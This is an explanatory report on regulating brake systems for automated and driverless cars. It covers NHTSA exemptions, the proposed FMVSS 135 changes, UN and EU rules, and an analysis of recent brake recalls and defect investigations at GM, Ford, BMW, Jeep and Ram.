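Applicants for a general exemption can argue that compliance would cause them substantial economic hardship. Makers of automated cars more often rely on one of the other grounds: a new safety feature, a low-emission vehicle, or an overall level of safety at least equal to that of a car that complies. A manufacturer arguing for equal overall safety could show that its car achieves the same stopping distances without a pedal, but it should also have to show what replaces the driver's response to a brake fault.

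In June 2025, NHTSA changed how it handles general exemptions. It used to set one list of conditions for the whole life of the vehicles. For automated cars, it can now attach an operational authorisation that it revises as the technology develops. A manufacturer might start with a small, low-speed service and later apply to expand it. The authorisation could also let NHTSA tighten the conditions quickly if a brake fault were found, for instance by lowering the permitted speed.

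Special exemptions are quicker, and companies have used them much more. From 2016 to 2025, NHTSA issued them for more than 460 imported automated vehicles in over 360 projects. It opened the programme to American-built vehicles in April 2025 and announced the first demonstration exemption for them that August.

Popa (2026), in *Trump DOT proposes dropping brake pedal requirement for autonomous vehicles*, expects the proposal to help Tesla's Cybercab and Zoox's cars, which are built purely for automated driving. NHTSA's account of the two programmes doesn't name the exempted companies or list the brake requirements it has waived, so it doesn't show whether the Cybercab or Zoox's cars are exempt from the pedal rule, or on what conditions. A buyer or city authority assessing one of these cars should ask for the exemption letter or the manufacturer's certification, since the conditions may limit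 where and how the car can operate.

NHTSA expects that carmakers may no longer need individual exemptions if it adopts its proposed changes to FMVSS 135 and four other standards. The public would then lose the chance to comment on a particular car before it goes on sale.

### The UN and European rules

In countries that use type approval, an authority examines the car before sale. The UN has separate rules for braking equipment and for the ADS that commands it, and a driverless car needs to satisfy both. The European Union has had its own rules for approving fully automated vehicles since 2022. These rules, set out in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, first applied to vehicles built in small series.

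| Rules | What they require after a brake fault | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US proposal for FMVSS 135 | The existing limits on stopping distance | Comment period over, no final rule |
| UN Regulation 13-H, Supplement 2 | Secondary braking adapted to cars that an ADS drives | Put forward for a vote in June |
| UN regulation and global technical regulation on ADS | A stop in a mitigated risk condition | Adopted on 24 June |
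| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | A manoeuvre to a minimal risk condition | In force |

The supplement to Regulation 13-H addresses many of the same issues as the American proposal. It came from a task force reviewing the UN's vehicle regulations to find those that assume a human driver. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it would set test procedures for vehicles without manual controls and allow an alternative test of brake actuation in a stationary vehicle. That matters because several existing tests, such as the 20 full strokes for electric control, depend on someone pressing a pedal.

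Unlike the American proposal, the supplement specifies secondary braking for automated vehicles, including those with nobody to press a pedal. The World Forum had planned to consider the text in March 2026, but its steering committee recommended postponing this until June.

The two sets of rules also differ on how to handle a passenger pressing the brake pedal by accident. The UN supplement would let a car disable its braking controls while the ADS is driving, so a car with both manual and automated modes could keep a pedal for its human driver and still prevent accidental braking by passengers. NHTSA would leave all existing requirements in place for such a car. The UN approach deals more directly with accidental presses, but it adds a new risk that the pedal stays disabled after a person has taken over.

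The UN's new rules on automated driving systems (ADS) deal with the system that sends the braking command. The draft of the rules that NHTSA put out for comment in January 2026 included requirements for the driving itself and for the manufacturer's safety management, test methods and monitoring of cars in use. It also required a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough.

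A safety case can cover the gap that FMVSS 135 leaves. To argue that a car will reach a mitigated risk condition after a fault, the manufacturer has to consider the computers and their commands as well as the brakes. An assessor could reject the car with two brake units and a single computer, even though it stops within the legal distance. But a safety case has no equivalent of the 70 m limit, so two assessors could reach different conclusions about the same evidence, and both may miss a fault that the manufacturer overlooked.

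The UN adopted these rules in two forms. Countries that use type approval can apply the UN regulation, while the global technical regulation is also open to countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars. The United States voted in favour, but the text has no direct force there, and NHTSA would have to turn it into a federal standard. That may be difficult, because American law requires such standards to be stated in objective terms, and much of a safety case depends on judgement.

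UN regulations also need time to take effect after adoption. If the ADS regulation takes about seven months, as the amendments on electric brakes did, it will enter into force in early 2027.

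## What recalls and defect investigations show

Recalls and defect investigations show which brake faults appear in cars on the road. In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report the fault, its cause and the planned remedy to NHTSA. Owners can also complain to NHTSA or petition it to investigate. The agency starts with a preliminary evaluation and follows with a more thorough engineering analysis if doubts remain.

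The table lists six recent American cases. NHTSA has not yet decided whether the Jeeps or the GM cars with a failing booster have a safety defect.

| Case | Vehicles | Braking left | Warning | Known harm | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeep Grand Cherokee, booster failure (petition, December 2026) | 261,685 | Unassisted pedal, by one owner's account | Under review | Under review | None yet |
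| GM electric cars, anti-lock software (recall, October 2026) | 67,380 | Little or none until the driver presses the pedal again | None reported | 20 minor crashes, 2 reports of minor injuries | New software |
| Ram 1500 Classic, pedal-sensor software (recall, November 2026) | 82,843 | Ordinary braking, eventually without stability control | Stability-control warnings | 1 crash, no injuries | New software |
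| GM "eBoost" brakes, booster failure (investigation, August 2026) | 1,164,820 | Unassisted pedal | Chime, message and lamps | 22 crashes or fires, 6 injuries | None yet |
| Ford trucks and SUVs, booster failure (recall, July 2025) | 312,120 | Unassisted pedal | Lamps, messages and chime | No deaths or injuries reported | New software |
| BMW one-unit brake, module failure (recall, February 2024) | 266,716 | Unassisted pedal, or braking without anti-lock | Lamp and message | None known | New brake module |

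### Lost assistance, with the pedal still connected

Four of the six cases involve a car that loses its power assistance but keeps the hydraulic link to the pedal. The largest concerns eBoost, an electric brake system that GM fits to electric cars, pickups and ordinary SUVs. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in April 2024, after owners of the 2023 Cadillac Lyriq complained of a hard pedal followed by a "Brake System Failure" message (*ODI Resume*, 2026).

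GM's investigations pointed to a fractured spindle in the booster. According to GM, a car with this fault keeps its power assistance, anti-lock braking, stability control and traction control until it comes to a stop, and then loses them all. GM says the car also sounds a chime, shows a message, lights several lamps and limits its speed to 70 km/h.

That speed limit is sensible, but it helps only drivers who press the pedal hard. In the example car from the earlier sections, a driver pushing an unassisted pedal with 500 N could stop from 72 km/h within 70 m, while a driver pushing with the usual 200 N would need about 150 m to stop from 70 km/h.

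Some owners told NHTSA about a worse failure, in which the assistance cut out immediately, while the car was still moving. In the unverified *NHTSA Complaint #11698288*, the owner of a 2023 GMC Canyon reports losing the power steering and most of the braking at 70–75 mph in heavy traffic. The truck limited its speed to 62 mph, and the owner coasted across the lanes to the shoulder. Everything worked again after the truck had been switched off for about 30 seconds.

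A restart can't repair a broken spindle, and 62 mph is not the limit GM described. If the account is accurate, this truck had some other fault, perhaps in software (as the owner believed) or in a power supply that the brakes and steering share. In August 2026, NHTSA began an engineering analysis of every GM model with eBoost and included the GM-built Honda Prologue and Acura ZDX for comparison.

In Ford's case, the booster's control module can fail while the car is moving or, according to a letter from NHTSA to Ford, while the driver is using a driver-assistance feature. The driver's foot may then be on the floor. Suppose the booster fails at 110 km/h while adaptive cruise control is slowing the car for a queue ahead. A driver who takes two seconds to notice, find the pedal and press it will travel 61 m in that time, and the pedal will then be hard to push.

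About 70% of the vehicles were F-150 pickups. Ford searched its supplier's process and maintenance records to find the affected vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V488* (2025). In December 2025, Ford filed another recall of Bosch boosters in the same model lines (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V823*).

BMW's recall involves Continental's one-unit brake. According to the recall summary reproduced in Justia's *BMW XM 2024*, the unit may lose power assistance, or the anti-lock and stability functions may stop working properly. In its chronology, BMW mentions a "process anomaly" and a configuration update, and says it widened the recall in August 2024 "in an abundance of caution".

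Some of the replacement modules were faulty too. In *Recall 24V-739* (2024), BMW told dealers to redo earlier replacements with new part numbers. This repeat recall covered 11,579 vehicles (*Integrated brake system malfunction*). BMW (2025) later reminded owners, through the car and its app, that the pedal might need more force. The reminder is useful because uninformed drivers did badly in Jamson and Smith's tests.

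A separate BMW recall shows that the hydraulic backup can be weaker than it would be if only the booster failed. According to *Recall 24V697000*, welds in the brake module's servomotor may break, which removes both the power assistance and the rear brakes. In the illustrative one-unit car, a 500 N push on the pedal normally gives 4.3 m/s² without assistance. If the front brakes provide 70% of the braking force, losing the rear brakes reduces this to 3.0 m/s², and a 200 N push gives only 1.2 m/s². From 100 km/h, the 500 N push then stops the car in about 139 m instead of 100 m.

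Mercedes had a similar problem twenty years earlier with Sensotronic, its first brake-by-wire system. It recalled about 680,000 cars in May 2004 because the electronic braking could cut out, leaving the driver with a hydraulic backup that needed a longer, harder push on the pedal. A recall of 1.3 million cars in March 2005 covered Sensotronic again, along with other electrical faults. Mercedes returned the E-Class to conventional hydraulic brakes in 2006.

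The Jeep case is at a much earlier stage and so far shows only that complaints exist. The headline of Boursorama's *La NHTSA ouvre une enquête sur un défaut* (2026) calls it an investigation, but the article describes NHTSA reviewing a petition, which the agency may still reject. The concern is failure of the electric brake booster. *Nearly 262,000 Jeep SUVs face federal review over potential brake assist failure* (Miller, 2026) adds that the review includes the longer Grand Cherokee L.

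### Software that lets go of the brakes

In the recall of GM's electric cars, pressing the brake pedal did not provide a backup while the fault lasted. GM first described the problem in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24V-589* (2024), which covered 21,469 all-wheel-drive Lyriqs. On a dry road below 25 mph, the anti-lock system could falsely detect wheel slip. If the wheels then moved in a particular sequence, the system kept releasing the brake pressure.

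The valves of an anti-lock system act on pressure from both the driver and the booster, so one software error that kept the valves in the wrong position defeated both sources of braking force. A working booster, a sound master cylinder and a hard press on the pedal don't help when this happens.

Daily Voice's *Dangerous Defects Force Huge Recall Of GM Vehicles* (2026) describes the trigger as light braking in a sharp, slow turn while the car crosses a bump or dip, such as the end of a driveway. These conditions could plausibly make an anti-lock controller err, because it works from wheel speeds. In a tight turn the inner wheels turn more slowly than the outer ones, and a bump briefly changes the load on one wheel.

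The driver can restore the brakes by pressing the pedal again, but this might take a second, and a car moving at 10 km/h rolls 2.8 m in that time. That is often more than the distance to the garage door. GM began its second investigation after a 2024 Lyriq struck a garage.

By July 2026, 21,304 of the 21,469 cars in the first recall (99%) had received the new software, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V589* (2026), but GM found that the repair had not fully solved the problem. The second recall covers three times as many cars and adds the Chevrolet Blazer EV and two more Cadillacs.

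The 2024 software corrected the false detection of wheel slip. A more robust repair would also limit the effect of any false detection. For example, the controller could restore brake pressure whenever the driver is still braking and the wheels have turned freely for a few tenths of a second, even if it still detects slip. The car would then recover from false detections whose causes the engineers had not found.

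The fault also affected the Acura ZDX, which loses its brakes in the same very specific circumstances as its GM counterparts, according to *Acura ZDX Recalled For Temporary Loss Of Braking Like Its GM Brethren* (Carter, 2026). Sharing software between models saves money and lets one maker learn from another's crashes, but it also spreads each mistake to more cars.

A smaller recall from June 2026 involves software that may switch off stability control, electronic brake assistance or both. Chrysler describes the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V414* (2026), which covers 11,980 Jeep Grand Wagoneers. ZF supplies the booster, master cylinder and brake control module as one assembly. If the stability-control pump were a separate unit with its own controller, it could have helped the driver brake after the booster failed. In these cars the same software controls both, so the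 driver may have to rely on leg force alone. Chrysler concluded that the cars might not meet the American standards for brakes and stability control.

### Warnings that mislead or disappear

The Ram recall grew out of seven complaints that Chrysler's safety staff learned of in February 2026. The complaints concerned a commercial truck fleet whose brake lights stayed on and whose stability-control warnings appeared. In *Chrysler Recalls 82,843 Ram 1500 Trucks Over Brake Software Bug*, Potter traces both problems to software that fails to adjust as the pedal's resting position drifts over the years, so the truck treats a released pedal as a pressed one.

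*Stellantis recalls 82,000 Ram trucks over anti-lock brake software bug* (Mion, 2026) describes a fault that turns on a truck's brake lights with no foot on the pedal, so drivers behind can't tell when it is really slowing. The truck can also shift out of Park without the driver braking, and it eventually loses stability control, forward collision warning and a function that parks it automatically. NHTSA says the fault could raise the risk of a crash.

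Potter mentions no loss of ordinary braking, so this case looks minor. It would be more serious in a car with electromechanical brakes, where a false pedal reading is a false request to brake. Extra sensors might not help. If the pedal itself has moved, three sensors attached to it will all report the same wrong position, and comparing them won't reveal the error. The designer needs a check that doesn't depend on the pedal's resting place, such as a force sensor or the position of the accelerator.

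Some cars have had the opposite fault, a warning lamp that goes out too soon. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V594* describes a 2025 recall of cars with ZF brake software in which the stability-control lamp came on correctly after a failure but might not stay lit after the next start. Incorrect memory parameters caused the fault. A driver who restarted the car and saw no warning would probably assume that the problem had gone away. To prevent this, a UN rule requires cars to store certain faults and show them again at the next start.

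Even a correct warning often comes too late to help with the first stop. In Ford's case, the lamps, messages and chime start when the assistance is lost, according to AARP, an American organisation for older people. Chrysler lists no warning before failure for the Grand Wagoneer. Warnings this late made no significant difference in Jamson and Smith's simulator study. A late warning can still prompt the owner to have the car repaired before the brakes fail again.

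### Backups that drivers can't use in time

An unassisted hydraulic brake can frighten the driver even when it works as designed. In vindecoder.site's *NHTSA ODI #11603787*, a man who lost the power brakes in a 2023 Grand Cherokee reports pushing with all his leg strength and shifting into neutral before the car would stop. He believed that his wife, who usually drove it, could not have stopped it.

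This is a single unverified complaint, but it fits the research on leg strength and failed boosters. Regulators could fairly count the stop as a success for the backup, although the owner clearly didn't see it that way. Shifting into neutral was a good idea because it removed any remaining push from the engine, but few drivers would think of it in an emergency.

The GM anti-lock fault requires much less strength from the driver but leaves even less time to respond. The driver has to lift the foot and press again, against the instinct to keep pushing. Of the 24 complaints that GM linked to the fault, 20 (83%) involved a crash. The crash rate among all failures may be lower, because someone whose brakes fade for a moment in an empty driveway may never report it, or may assume the mistake was their own.

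The Ford and BMW recalls together covered almost 580,000 vehicles. Ford reported no deaths or injuries, and BMW knew of no accidents. This is mildly encouraging about the pedal as a backup, but the recall figures don't show whether drivers coped well with many failures or very few cars failed.

### Brake hardware in driverless fleets

There is little public evidence about failed brake hardware in driverless cars. The closest link is that NHTSA lists the Cruise Origin, GM's abandoned driverless shuttle, among the vehicles with GM's eBoost system. NHTSA reports no failure count for the Origin, so there is no reason to think that one ever lost its brakes through an eBoost failure.

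GM's plan for a broken spindle relies on a driver. If brake assistance lasts until the car has stopped, an empty car can park itself safely, as long as it then applies the parking brake and stays parked. A chime and a 70 km/h limit would not help on the next trip, because nobody would be there to press the unassisted pedal. If the assistance stops immediately, as some owners report, an empty car needs a second powered braking unit to take over right away.

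GM also recalled 2,890 Chevrolet Equinox EVs because an incorrect setting in the brake control module prevented adaptive cruise control from braking, according to InsideEVs. The fault affected braking requested by the computer, so a driver could still brake with the pedal. A driverless car has no one to press the pedal, so the same fault would leave it unable to brake unless a separate controller could send the request.

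Most braking recalls of driverless fleets have concerned software rather than hardware. Cruise in 2024 and Zoox in 2025 recalled software that could brake hard without good reason, and Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after its cars had driven past stopped school buses. In these cases the brakes responded correctly to faulty software commands, so a better backup brake would not have prevented the failures.

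News reports often say a car "failed to stop" both when it wrongly sent no braking command and when it sent one but the brakes didn't respond. An investigator can tell these apart by comparing the car's record of braking commands with the measured pressure or clamping force. If the car sent a command and the force didn't follow, the brakes or the connection to them failed.

Driverless cars' brakes may sometimes fail despite the lack of hardware recalls. If 5,000 cars each ran 5,000 hours a year, and each had two brake channels that each failed once in a million hours on average, the fleet would have about 50 channel failures a year. If the other channel worked every time, the cars would stop, technicians would replace the parts, and the public would probably hear nothing.

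### How the failures compare with the predictions

Most of these failures belong to types that engineers had described in advance.

| Type of failure | Where engineers expected it | Where it turned up |
|---|---|---|
| Power assistance lost, pedal still connected | The legal tests of secondary braking | GM eBoost, Ford, BMW, Mercedes, and the Jeep complaints |
| Anti-lock system keeps releasing a wheel that has grip | Becker and colleagues' analysis of unsafe commands | GM electric cars and the Acura ZDX |
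| One fault removes boost and stability control | Analysis of shared causes in one-unit brakes | BMW, Jeep Grand Wagoneer |
| A known fault disappears from the dashboard | Rules on latent faults | Recall 25V594 |
| The repair leaves the fault in place or brings a new one | Seldom part of a design analysis | GM's 2024 software, BMW's replacement modules |

The anti-lock case is the most striking match. Becker and colleagues published their example in 2018, four years before GM built the first of the recalled Lyriqs. Knowing about a type of failure was evidently not enough to prevent it, because the engineers also had to find the particular combination of turn, bump and light braking that triggered it. They had not found all of it when they first attempted a repair.

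Repairs deserve more attention than they usually get, because a new software version or replacement module changes the design or the production process and can reach thousands of cars in weeks. An engineer should repeat the relevant fault tests on the repaired car and look for other ways the same dangerous outcome could occur.

The known causes in the six cases are software mistakes, production problems and broken mechanical parts. None of the cases involves two independent channels failing by chance in the same hour, which is the event that the simplest reliability calculations describe. The ISO 26262 target for random hardware failures therefore has little relevance to most of these cases.

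Recalls exaggerate that pattern, though, because a manufacturer recalls cars when many of them share a weakness. If solder joints crack at random in two cars, dealers replace the controllers under warranty and there is no recall. Random failures could therefore be fairly common and still be almost absent from the recall records.

### What the counts leave out

The number of recalled vehicles measures how many might have a fault, and manufacturers estimate the affected share in different ways. Chrysler estimated 100% for the Grand Wagoneers, while GM estimated 1% for the first Lyriq recall, even though the cause was a software defect. GM's figure may be its estimate of how many cars would ever meet the conditions that triggered the fault. Multiplying vehicles by these percentages would suggest that the much smaller Jeep recall involved over 50 times as many defective cars.

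Crash figures depend heavily on who reported them. In the eBoost investigation, 21 of the 227 complaints NHTSA had received from owners (9%) involved a crash or fire, compared with one of the 531 reports GM supplied (0.2%). Owners have a strong reason to write to a regulator after a crash, but they take a car with a hard pedal and a warning lamp to a dealer.

The Ram recall shows that a few complaints can point to a much larger problem. NHTSA originally had seven complaints, but by October 2026 Chrysler had logged 6,001 warranty claims, twelve customer-assistance records and three field reports that might involve the fault. The warranty claims equal about 7% of the recalled trucks.

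Some brake faults never lead to recalls. General Motors sent dealers a bulletin about 2025 and 2026 Cadillac Optiqs and Chevrolet Equinox EVs that may slow less than they should when the anti-lock system is working at low speed and the road changes from smooth to rough. The remedy is again new software. A count of recalls alone would miss this case, although it resembles the one that sent a Lyriq into a garage.

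The eBoost figures allow only a rough estimate of the failure rate. If the 1.16 million vehicles had spent an average of 18 months on the road at 400 hours a year, they would have run for about 700 million hours. The 745 reported incidents would then mean one loss of assistance in roughly 940,000 hours. This is close to the rate of one failure in a million hours used for a single brake channel in the earlier examples, but the agreement is partly luck. The driving time is a guess, some owners never reported their failures, and some of the reported incidents may have had other causes.

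The largest gap in recall and defect data is the cases where backup braking worked. If a booster fails and the driver stops the car by pressing the pedal harder, the only record may be a fault code and a dealer's invoice. Manufacturers with connected cars could record every switch to backup braking, along with the speed, pedal force and deceleration, and the total distance the fleet has driven. These records would show how often the service brake fails and how often the backup then stops the car in time.
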